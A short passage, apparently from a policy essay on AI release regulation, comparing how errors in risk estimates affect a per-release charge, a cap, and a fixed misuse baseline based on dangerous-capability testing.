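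Errors in risk estimates distort a price most, because it depends on estimates of both probability and harm. If both are half what they should be, the charge is a quarter of the right amount. Halving a risk estimate also halves the charge for every release, whereas under a cap it helps only a developer close to the limit. For misuse, errors affect the fixed baseline least, because developers can test directly how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. But those tests don't show how likely anyone is to attempt it, so even the baseline depends partly on judgment.
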